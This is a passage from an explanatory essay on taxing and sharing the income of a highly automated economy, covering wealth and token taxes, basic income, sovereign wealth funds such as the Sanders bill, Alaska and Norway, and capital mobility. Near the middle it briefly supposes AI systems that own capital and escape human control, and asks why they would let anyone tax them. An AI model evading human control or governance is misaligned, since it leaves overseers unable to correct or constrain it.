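In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax with equal payments would be efficient in a fully automated economy. But they object that it wouldn't stop ownership from concentrating. The two sisters in the earlier example, whose fortunes grew by 10% and 18% a year, could both buy less, but the gap between their fortunes would keep widening. To prevent that, the government would have to take just under 7% of the richer sister's wealth every year, if she kept saving at the same rate.

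Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital itself. They care about who owns capital because ownership brings power. If equal incomes were the only aim, they say, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. A progressive consumption tax would have nearly the same effect as a capital tax if everyone believed it would last. But the rich could put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate, and keep control of their capital in the meantime.

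A wealth tax is harder to run than a VAT. Officials would have to value start-ups whose shares nobody trades, and Dynan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the American constitution allows a federal wealth tax. Owners could also move their capital abroad. The government could avoid the valuation problem by collecting shares instead of cash. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes a bill that would take a 50% stake in AI companies this way.

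The right rate for a wealth tax also depends on what capital earns. A 2% tax takes 40% of the income from an investment earning 5%, but 10% of the income from one earning 20%. A rate that seems harsh now could be too low to stop wealth inequality from growing in a fully automated economy, especially if the largest fortunes earned the highest returns.

Trammell and Patel think that taxing large inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive. People seem to care less about what their heirs will spend than about their own future spending, and about half of what they leave is money they would have used if they had lived longer. The government could use the proceeds to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment for every baby. But the tax would raise little if AI-driven medicine let the rich live for centuries.

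Another option is to make the rich spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations must. If the government confiscated any shortfall, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some level. Trammell and Patel add that poorer people might need the opposite rule, a limit on spending, so that they didn't use up the only assets they and their children would ever have.

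### Taxing land and other rents

A tax on economic rent, the income beyond what is needed to keep someone supplying something, does not discourage saving or work. If a new metro station raises a kiosk owner's profit, she will stay open even if the city takes the entire increase. Land is the standard example, because people can't produce less of it or move it abroad when the tax goes up. Korinek and Lockwood also mention radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits.

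Taxes on land and other natural resources make sense whether AI replaces some work or nearly all of it, but they can't yet raise much. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at no more than about 5%, and that share limits the revenue because nobody would want to own land taxed at more than it could earn. Urban land would add to the total, though much of its value comes from being near other people. Natural resources' share would presumably rise towards 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but that could be a long way off.

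The profits of AI companies with little competition might be a larger source of rent, but it is hard to distinguish that rent from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion in AI. Nine lose everything and the tenth gets back $120 billion. Its profit looks like a windfall, but the ten companies together have made a return of only 20%. If the government took most of the winner's profit, few investors would try again.

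In theory, a cash-flow tax solves this problem. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once but can't deduct interest. With a 30% tax, a $100 million investment costs the company $70 million after the deduction. If the investment pays back $105 million, the company keeps $73.5 million, so it earns 5% on its own money, the same as it would without the tax. If the investment pays back $200 million, the government gets $60 million for the $30 million it gave up.

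The government is in effect a silent partner with a 30% stake, so it also bears 30% of the losses. OpenAI's expected cash shortfall of $45 billion this year could entitle it to a refund of around $13.5 billion, which would be hard to explain to voters.

### Taxing robots, chips and tokens

Many recent proposals would tax AI directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips and robotaxis, among other things, with payers ranging from chip importers to employers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces some of these ideas to an older debate about taxing robots, and notes that AI is harder to tax than robots because it is intangible, mobile and built into other services.

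Part of the case for robot taxes is that they protect workers who can't easily change jobs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2017) that taxing robots is optimal only while the current generations of routine workers are still in the workforce. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people who do mental work start to consider switching to manual jobs. Both arguments depend on there still being jobs worth protecting, so they apply to partial replacement.

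*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why taxing profits wouldn't save jobs from automation. Suppose a firm would make $10 million a year with its clerks and $12 million if it replaced them with software. After a 30% profit tax, it would keep $7 million with the clerks and $8.4 million with the software, so it would still replace them. A $3 million tax on the software would make keeping the clerks more profitable, but the firm would then make $2 million less profit to share.

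Because of such losses, Korinek and Lockwood would tax only what AI provides to consumers, and not the machines that businesses use, as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. The same applies to tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. A tax on a family's chatbot subscription works like VAT, whereas a tax on the tokens a hospital uses to read scans makes health care more expensive. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want more research on token taxes and also favour taxing consumption at this stage.

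Congressman Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, argues that a tax on AI tokens would raise money even if employers fired workers before AI companies made a profit, and would raise more as AI use grew. A bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly.

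Growiec and colleagues doubt that revenue from taxing AI services would keep up with the economy. In their model, AI software's share of income falls towards zero, so a percentage tax would raise a shrinking share of output, whether AI replaced some work or nearly all of it. A fixed charge per token would avoid this for a while, but it would become an enormous tax as tokens got cheaper. If the price of a thousand tokens fell from ten cents to a tenth of a cent, a one-cent charge on them would go from a 10% tax to a 1,000% tax.

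Growiec and colleagues think a token tax might reduce inequality more in the short run than a general capital tax would, because ownership of AI is so concentrated. Companies could avoid some of the token tax by charging less for the software and more for something else.

Taxes on chips and robots would hold up much better under full replacement, because in this model the owners of hardware and other physical capital end up with all the income. The government could also auction a limited number of permits to build chips and robots, and pay out the proceeds as a dividend. This would be harder to evade than a tax on profits, because companies would have to pay before building anything. Electricity is also easy to measure and tax, although more efficient chips would use less of it for the same work.

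### Why economists rank these taxes differently

Korinek and Lockwood put consumption taxes first partly because their model assumes that everyone is equally patient, earns the same return on savings and expects tax rates never to change, and because it measures outcomes only by what people consume and how much they work. It therefore doesn't count the harm done when a billionaire never spends her fortune but uses it to influence elections. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to save more and earn higher returns, and they think concentrated ownership is dangerous in itself.

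Growiec and colleagues favour taxing capital or spreading its ownership for another reason. They find that a consumption tax narrows the gap less than a capital tax does, because it also reduces what wages and basic income can buy. But they assume that households keep saving enough to sustain growth, which removes the main argument against taxing capital. Their measures of inequality would also show no harm if a tax halved everyone's income.

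If AI replaces only some human labour, Korinek and Lockwood have the better argument, because most people would still earn wages, and those wages depend on investment in the machines and buildings they work with. If AI replaces all human labour, a consumption tax could still pay for a basic income while slowing growth less than other taxes would. A country that also wanted to keep a few families from controlling its economy would have to tax large fortunes and accept slower growth.

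Weinzierl thinks the choice of tax matters less than what happens to people who lose their occupations. He doubts that a basic income would be enough for them. He suggests using the revenue for large negative tax rates, which would top up people's pay for work they find meaningful but that earns little. In reply to this kind of proposal, Korinek and Lockwood say that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to take a job, such as stronger social ties or political stability.

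### When people consume little of the output

A consumption tax stops working if people consume only a tiny part of what the economy produces. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems produce most of the output and use most of it themselves, for instance to build more data centres for their own purposes. Something similar would happen if a few human owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest of their income.

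In their model, an AI system owns all the capital, and people live entirely on what the government takes from it in tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since whatever people take now can't grow any further. The best tax rate turns out to be

1 − β

where β is how much people value wellbeing next year relative to the same wellbeing this year. With β at 0.96, a common estimate, the rate is 4%, which is roughly the rate at which people discount the future. More patient societies should tax less and let the capital grow.

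This tax falls on the whole stock of capital, so even a 4% rate can take a large share of a year's growth. Suppose the AI system starts the year with $100 trillion of capital and has $120 trillion at the end, after its own spending. The tax takes $4.8 trillion, or about a quarter of the year's growth. A 10% tax would take $12 trillion, but it would leave less capital to grow. After about 15 years, people would receive more each year under the 4% tax, and the difference would keep increasing.

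The 4% result depends on an assumption about how much people want to even out their consumption over time. Fast growth is a reason to wait, because capital left alone will be worth much more later, but also a reason to take more now, because people will be much richer later. These effects cancel out exactly in the basic model. If people care more about evening out their consumption, the best rate is about 11% in an example with the same 20% growth.

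Governments could build such a tax on corporate taxes, which already apply to legal entities that aren't human. But they would have to change the rules, because companies can now deduct interest and depreciation, which exempts most of the ordinary return on capital.

Weinzierl isn't worried about taxing capital in this stage if humans still control the AI, since a society with such abundance can do with less investment. If humans don't control it, he asks why the AI systems would let anyone tax them. A government can use Korinek and Lockwood's formula to work out how much to take from owners who have more than they can spend, or from AI systems that obey the law, but it can't use the formula to make an AI system pay.

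## Cash, services or shares: how the money could reach people

A government that has raised enough money can hand it out as cash or spend it on free services. It can also give people shares, or hold the shares itself and pass on what they earn. These schemes might be worth the same to a household in their first year, but they differ in who controls the machines that produce the income and in how easily the payments could shrink later.

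### How much a government would have to pay out

The United States produces roughly $90,000 in goods and services per person each year. Paying everyone $45,000 a year would take half of that output today. If output per person grew tenfold, the same payment would take 5%. The table uses today's prices.

| Output per head | Share of output needed to pay everyone $45,000 | Share needed to pay everyone $20,000 |
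|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 50% | 22% |
| Twice today's | 25% | 11% |
| Five times | 10% | 4.4% |
| Ten times | 5% | 2.2% |

Paying everyone $45,000 would take about 5% of output if output had grown tenfold. That looks manageable, since American governments now collect about 25% of output in taxes. But the jobs might disappear long before then. If most of them went when output had only doubled, the payments would take about 25% of output, as much as all taxes bring in now, and governments would still have to fund schools and the army.

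If AI replaces only part of human work, paying everyone is a poor use of money. Output might grow by half, so paying each person $45,000 would still take a third of total output, and most of the money would go to people who still earned wages. Compensating the workers who had lost out would take a much smaller sum.

### Who controls the capital

Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over the capital that earns the income.

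| Scheme | What people receive | How people can influence the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular, unconditional cash | They elect politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services, paid for from the returns on state-owned investments | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Income from shares or other assets of their own | They vote as shareholders themselves |
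| Universal basic capital with kill switches | The same income, plus a device connected to a machine | They can redirect the machine, shut it down or destroy it |

Trammell and Ho include the kill switches as an extreme case to make the principle clear. Owners could use them to stop their machines, much as strikers stop work, but a device that can destroy critical equipment would also be very dangerous.

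A state fund can give people as much control over companies as universal basic capital, or more. A government that votes 20% of a company's shares as one block can change the company's plans, whereas 340 million people with a few shares each would rarely vote together, or vote at all. Either scheme could also use non-voting shares, which would give people income but no control.

The table has no separate row for free public services because a government can pay for them from taxes or from a fund. Universal basic services, as Trammell and Ho describe them, would add food and housing to what Nordic welfare states already provide. Cash is better where needs differ, since one person may want a bigger flat and another a better wheelchair. But where extra cash would mostly push up prices, as it might with rents in a crowded city, services are better.

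People who want the security of owning capital could buy shares with their basic income, so it isn't obvious that the state should buy shares for them. Trammell and Ho see some possible reasons for it to do so. People used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. A national fund could also buy into private companies that small savers can't reach. And widespread ownership could protect everyone from domination by a few rich owners, but individuals have little reason to consider this benefit to others when deciding how many shares to buy.

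Giving people shares early is a form of predistribution, which spreads ownership in advance instead of taxing and transferring income afterwards. Growiec and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, point out that it also works as insurance. If AI companies come to earn a large part of national income, people who already own shares in them get some of it without a new tax. If the companies disappoint, the shares are worth little, but most people probably still have jobs.

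### A share of computing power

Governments could also hand out computing power. In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman suggested that everyone might get a slice of a future OpenAI model's computing capacity, which they could use, resell or donate. He called this universal basic compute.

Such a slice is partly a service and partly an asset. A student could use hers to run an AI tutor, and a retired farmer could rent his to a drug company. Most people need food and housing more than computation, so they would probably rent out most of their slice. For them, the scheme would work like a dividend.

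How much people received from a right to computing would depend on how the government defined it. A right to a fixed number of computing hours loses value as computing gets cheaper. If the price fell by 99%, an allowance that once rented for $10,000 a year would bring in $100. A right to a fixed percentage of all computing capacity would grow with the total. If AI replaced all human labour, that percentage could be very valuable, because hardware owners might then receive most income. While production still depends on people, it would be a useful addition to wages but couldn't replace them.

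### Why payments must grow and holdings must stay put

A basic income that keeps up only with prices falls behind in a fast-growing economy. Suppose the government starts paying everyone $45,000 when this is 5% of output per head, and output per head then grows by 10% a year. After 20 years, the payment is worth 0.7% of output per head. People can still buy the same food and clothes, but to get a flat in a popular city they have to bid against owners of capital who have become almost seven times richer.

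Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest tying the payment to total output or to the stock of capital. Output, the capital stock and capital income could all grow at different rates. If capital's share of income rose from a third to 90%, capital income would become 2.7 times as large relative to output. A payment tied to capital income would grow with it, but might drop in a bad year, when people without wages would have nothing else to live on. Basing each payment on average capital income over several years would soften the drop.

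Any such formula would have opponents. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital needs no formula, because people's holdings grow along with everyone else's capital.

Giving people shares works only as long as they keep them. If 5% of the remaining holders sold everything each year, perhaps to pay for an operation or a gambling debt, only about a fifth of people would still own anything after 30 years. Most of the buyers would already be rich. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of managers and financiers ended up with much of the country's industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer their basic capital or accumulate more of it.

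The ban also has to cover borrowing. A woman who promises a lender her next 30 years of dividends in return for cash today has in effect sold her shares. Trammell and Ho note that Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security pensions, and a similar rule could protect a basic income.

People could still have some choice over their investments. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult coupons to invest in mutual funds. People could move their coupons between funds but not exchange them for money, and when a person died, their coupons would return to the state. The state could then give coupons to the next generation without taking any from the living.

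### What trials of cash payments have found

The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. The participants had low incomes, lived in Texas or Illinois, and were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. A lottery decided who would get the $1,000, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month.

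The larger payments reduced work somewhat. Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour market, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, an eighth of the $12,000 they received each year, so they were still far better off. They spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

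Growiec and colleagues report that trials and other studies generally find small effects on work and improvements in wellbeing and financial security. No country has yet adopted a permanent universal basic income.

These findings are useful for an economy that still needs workers, though a permanent scheme might reduce work more. The American recipients knew that the money would stop, so they had good reason to keep their jobs. Three years of payments came to $36,000, whereas $12,000 a year forever is worth $240,000 at 5% interest. The trial was also too small to change wages or rents, and nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes to fund it.

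Trials are much less informative about life after full replacement. If machines produce everything, people working an hour less would hardly affect output. The more important questions are whether the payments will continue for decades, and whether people can live well when neither they nor their neighbours have a job to go back to. Researchers cannot answer these questions by paying 1,000 people for three years in a country where most other adults work.

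### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has sent a yearly cheque to nearly every resident since 1982. The money comes from the earnings of the Alaska Permanent Fund, in which voters decided in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties.

The cheques don't seem to have put Alaskans off working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2018), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people work less, while local shops hire more staff because people spend the money there. In a fully automated economy, the shops would have no reason to hire anyone.

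The dividend's political history is less encouraging. For more than 30 years the state set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, which left the state budget in deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut it from over $2,000 to $1,022 per person. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. The legislature has since also used the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so a larger dividend leaves less money for things like schools and roads.

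Alaskans received a dividend of $3,284 each in 2022, when oil prices were high, but $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would create a national fund partly modelled on Alaska's. The state constitution protects the money saved in the Permanent Fund, which no politician has been able to spend, but not the dividend, even though almost every voter gets one.

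### Norway's fund

Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest oil revenue. According to the British magazine Prospect, it now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Under a rule that the main parties support, Norway aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value in a typical year, which is the government's estimate of the long-run return after inflation. That comes to nearly $12,000 per citizen a year, and it goes into the ordinary budget for hospitals, pensions and schools rather than directly to each citizen.

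The rule isn't part of the constitution, but left-wing and right-wing governments have broadly kept to it. One reason may be that Norwegians don't receive a yearly cheque that they could compare with last year's. Norway was also rich and well governed before it found oil, which certainly helps.

Norway also avoided some difficulties that a fund of AI shares would face. It used oil money to buy small stakes in thousands of foreign companies at market prices, so a fall in the price of oil doesn't destroy its savings. The United States has no comparable surplus to invest. Prospect reports that economists on the left and right have warned that a fund would add to the national debt, because the federal government already spends more than it collects. One way to avoid borrowing is to take shares from companies without paying for them.

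### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax, paid in newly issued shares, that would give the government half of each large AI or robotics company. It covers companies that receive more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, the chips and other hardware that go into them, or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and hand them over. An investor who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. Large companies that also do other business would first have to split off their AI operations.

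The shares would go into a fund, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But the payments would be that large only if all the money went on cheques, and the bill would also let Congress spend it on health care, education and housing.

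A thousand dollars a year is welcome but can't replace a wage. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, by Prospect's figures, so the total payout would equal about 3% of their pay. Giving everyone $20,000 a year would take $6.8 trillion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value a year, it would need to hold $136 trillion, which is 19 times the proposed amount and more than the world produces in a year. That is $400,000 per American, close to what Norway has saved per citizen.

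If the fund's shares earned 7% a year and it paid out 5%, the fund would take about 150 years to grow to $136 trillion. If they earned 20%, as they might under full replacement, it would take about 21 years. The fund could therefore become a main source of income in a fully automated economy, but people who lost their jobs in the first decade or two would need other support.

Congress would also have to approve the spending for the payout, as Alaska's legislature does. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won Congress in November, but the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. If it became law, the companies or their shareholders might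 challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

### Where the dividend would come from

In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) points out that technology companies pay very small dividends because they reinvest their profits. The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts AI investment in the United States at close to $600 billion in 2026. OpenAI still spends more than it takes in, so it has no profits to distribute.

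The fund could sell shares instead. If it sold 5% of them each year, it would have less than half left after 14 years, and it would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold. The bill rules out any payout that would require the fund to sell, so early payments would probably have to be much smaller than $1,000, or the government would have to borrow. This objection gets weaker as the industry matures. If AI companies ever earned a large part of national income, they could pay big dividends and still invest.

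### Effects on investment and share prices

American Action Forum thinks government stakes would "poison the well of innovation", because officials would pick winners and companies would compete for political favour. The bill would also discourage investment more directly. A tax on existing companies can't undo their past investments, but this one would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, even to pay its staff. The company would have to give the fund an equal number, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains.

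Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and the fund owns half of it. The company sells $100 million of new shares to build a data centre, which raises its value to $1.1 billion. It must also give the fund enough new shares to keep its half, which is now worth $550 million. The fund gains $50 million without paying anything, and the company's private owners lose the same amount. They would agree to the data centre only if they expected it to be worth at least twice what it cost. Start-ups would suffer most, since they depend on selling shares. An established company could reinvest its profits without this penalty, because the fund would give up its half of the dividends.

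Congress could fix much of this by exempting new shares that investors pay for, but the fund's stake would then shrink as companies grew. Sanders might want to keep some of the effect, since he argues that the public should be able to slow AI down.

The $7 trillion estimate assumes that share prices would not fall after the government took half the votes. If they fell by 40%, the fund would be worth $4.2 trillion and could pay each person about $620. Sanders's office replies that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payment would still lose part of it, probably at a bad time. The Congressional Research Service reports that several large technology companies with significant AI business make up over 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a crash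 in AI shares would also hurt pension funds and might cause a recession.

A diversified fund like Norway's would be safer. It might also capture more of the gains from fully replacing human labour, since these could go to the owners of robots, power stations or factories. The Sanders bill reaches some of these owners because it covers data centres, chips and robotics as well as AI developers.

### The state as owner and regulator

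A government that owns half of an industry may regulate it less strictly. Prospect observes that Norway keeps licensing oil and gas projects in the Arctic while promoting environmental sustainability. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, though sympathetic to the bill, concedes that the public would own a profitable but toxic asset. Voters who received $1,000 a year from data centres might object less to the pollution and job losses that came with them.

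The fund would also own half of companies that are supposed to compete with each other. American law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two rivals. Under the bill, a commission would appoint directors to all the companies and give them the same goals. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on coordination between rivals, since these directors would tend to vote alike without discussing it.

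Under the bill's safeguards, no more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and none could own AI shares. The president would have to choose them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would have to publish its votes. Its directors could put safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits.

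These rules would make it harder for a president to use the fund for personal or party advantage, but they don't remove the conflict between earning money from AI companies and restraining them. A director who votes to delay a profitable product also votes for a smaller dividend. Cameron therefore thinks the government would do better to regulate AI companies directly. If the main aim is income, the fund could hold shares without votes and leave safety to a regulator whose budget doesn't depend on those shares. That would give up the public control of AI that some supporters care about most, though people who mainly want the payments might not mind.

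### Trump, OpenAI and voluntary stakes

President Trump has also shown interest in public ownership of AI companies, through deals with them rather than a tax. In February 2025 he ordered plans for an American sovereign wealth fund, which American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* links to later talks with OpenAI. On 5 June 2026 he spoke of a concept in which "pieces could be given to the American public", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

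The equity stakes under discussion are much smaller than those in the Sanders bill. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is a one-off $176 per American. Axios adds that even a stake this small would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would hold assets that benefit from AI and share the returns with every citizen. Altman then suggested, in early talks with the administration, that OpenAI and other leading American developers each give the government 5% of their shares, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that value each year, each American would get about $6 a year.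 Even 5% stakes in all the companies covered by the Sanders bill would raise this to only about $100.

Prospect suggests that Altman may see a 5% stake as a small concession in return for protection against strict regulation, or for a ban on Chinese competitors. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), the plan might need an act of Congress, and it wasn't clear that the other companies would agree. Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the idea, and an October interview in which Trump said only that he might take such stakes.

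By 1 December 2026 the Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Its examples include the chipmaker Intel, U.S. Steel and several mining companies, but no leading AI developer. Trump was reported to be considering a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, although he had said he worried about the legal problems. Congress hasn't approved these investments, and Democrats are expected to investigate them when they take over in January. OpenAI's fund for the whole public is still a proposal.

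### The AI Dividend

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, designed an AI Dividend that would pay out only if AI seriously damaged jobs. He compares it to fire insurance in *AI Is Moving Fast*. It would begin after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity without more jobs. It would fund direct payments, help for workers changing jobs, and public oversight of AI safety.

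Part of the funding would come from a tax on AI use and part from warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the government holds a warrant for 10% of an AI company at a price that values the whole company at $5 trillion. If the company is never worth more than that, the warrant is worthless and investors lose very little. If it reaches $20 trillion, the government can pay $500 billion for shares worth $2 trillion and gain $1.5 trillion.

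Warrants would discourage investment less than taking half of every company now, and they would bring in the most money if AI companies became enormously profitable. But people could lose their jobs even if competition kept AI companies' profits low. The warrants might then pay nothing just when the triggers had been met, and the tax on AI use would have to fund the scheme. Bores proposed the plan while running for Congress, and it would need federal legislation.

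### Investment accounts for children

The United States has begun to give children capital. Trump Accounts, which opened in 2026, hold stock market investments for anyone under 18 with a Social Security number. In October the Treasury automatically created more than 60 million accounts, bringing the total to nearly 70 million, according to Asian Journal's *Treasury creates investment accounts for 60 million more children* (2026). Families still have to claim an account to manage it. American citizens born between 2025 and 2028 can get $1,000 from the government, and relatives and others can add up to $5,000 a year per child.

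Companies and rich donors are adding to the accounts. Since September, temporary rules have let them give shares instead of cash. SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, plan to give two SpaceX shares to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026). An Anthropic co-founder, reportedly Tom Brown, is also expected to make a large gift. Officials have discussed putting government-held AI shares into the accounts, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

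Total deposits passed $9 billion in late November, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. That is about $130 per account. At a return of 5% a year, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by a child's 18th birthday and could then produce $120 a year. At 20%, it would grow to nearly $27,000 by the same age.

Accounts that accept private contributions can also widen the gap between children. Assuming the same 5% return, a child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year would have roughly $138,000 at 18, more than 50 times as much as a child who gets only the government's money.

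Trump Accounts are better suited to a world where AI replaces some human labour than to one where it replaces all of it. Children can't touch the money until they turn 18, when they can spend it on things such as tuition, a business or a deposit on a home, according to Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts*. That could help a young woman train as a nurse, but the money would then be gone, so it wouldn't give her an income for life.

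In late November 2026 the accounts were still open only to children. Anthropic wants to make them permanent and extend them to adults, starting with young people entering work and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually including everyone of working age. Under its proposal, shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and can't make up for jobs that disappear soon, so it would combine them with income support.

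It would also let people withdraw money to retrain or move to a new city. This makes sense while there are jobs to move to, but if AI replaced all human labour, it would let people use up the one asset that could support them. Congress could allow withdrawals now and stop them if the jobs didn't come back, but it would then be cutting off access when millions of people without wages most wanted the money.

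## Capital that moves and countries without AI companies

A government can tax AI companies, or take a share of them, only while they are within its jurisdiction. If France raises its tax on robots, their owners can build the next ones in Ireland. Most countries also have no large AI company of their own, so their people would depend on what their governments could collect from foreign owners or on what foreign governments chose to pass on.

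### Why full replacement makes capital more mobile

Most countries already tax income from capital less than wages, and Trammell and Patel think this is mainly because capital moves so easily. People care much more about where they live than about where their shares earn money, so a higher tax on wages drives few workers abroad, but a higher tax on profits can soon send new investment elsewhere.

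Owners can avoid a tax without moving an existing factory abroad by building the next one in another country. Suppose an investor has $100 million of capital in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and she then reinvests all her returns in the other. The table shows how soon the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax country.

| Return on capital | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
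|---|---|
| 5% | about 8 years |
| 20% | about 2 years |
| 100% | about 7 months |

Trammell and Patel use rounder figures of about a decade at 5% and a year at 100%. By either estimate, a government that now has years to notice its mistake might have only months if machines were building more machines.

The table assumes that equipment never wears out. If the investor also stops replacing old equipment in the high-tax country, her capital shifts faster. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year, compared with 5 to 10% for capital in general. With chips, even at a 5% return, the high-tax country would have only $70 million left after one year, and the low-tax country would have twice as much, $140 million. Data centres are therefore already fairly mobile, long before AI can do every job.

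Most other businesses still need workers, which limits where they can move. A carmaker can't move to an empty island because nobody there could run the plant, but it could if robots ran it. Trammell and Patel add that new technology might let companies produce in international waters or in space, where no country has the right to tax them.

### What keeps capital within reach

A government can tax mobile capital up to the value of its territory's advantage over the next best place. If electricity for a data centre costs $50 million a year less in one country than anywhere else, that country can charge the owner almost $50 million a year extra before the owner would do better to leave. According to Trammell and Patel, American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there, so the Gulf governments have an advantage they can tax. Owners also have reason to pay for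 police, courts and armed forces. A company with a $10 billion data centre on a ship would need some country to protect it from pirates and enforce its contracts.

Rapid obsolescence also makes owners dependent on suppliers. A data centre that couldn't get new chips would lose about five sixths of its value in five years, so the few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could put pressure on tax havens by refusing to sell to them. But they could also use this power against countries that try to tax. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* reports that in August 2025 President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports to countries that kept taxes on American technology companies.

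Governments can also tax companies where their customers are. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal for a universal basic capital fund to which companies would contribute according to their sales in the country. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $40 billion and a tenth of its sales are in France. France could tax a tenth of the profit, $4 billion, wherever the company's servers were. The company could avoid the tax only by giving up its French customers. A consumption tax has the same advantage because it is charged where the customer is. But both taxes depend on people having money to spend, so they would raise little in a country whose people had lost their wages.

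Land can't move, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that. Taxing city land could raise more today, but much of that land's value would disappear if companies no longer needed to be near workers and customers.

A national fund that owns 5% of an AI company gets 5% of its dividends wherever the company or its servers move. Growiec and colleagues note that spreading ownership in this way could make high capital taxes unnecessary and so avoid driving capital abroad. But if the government takes the shares by law, founders may start their next companies in other countries. Buying the shares at market prices avoids this, but the government has to find the money.

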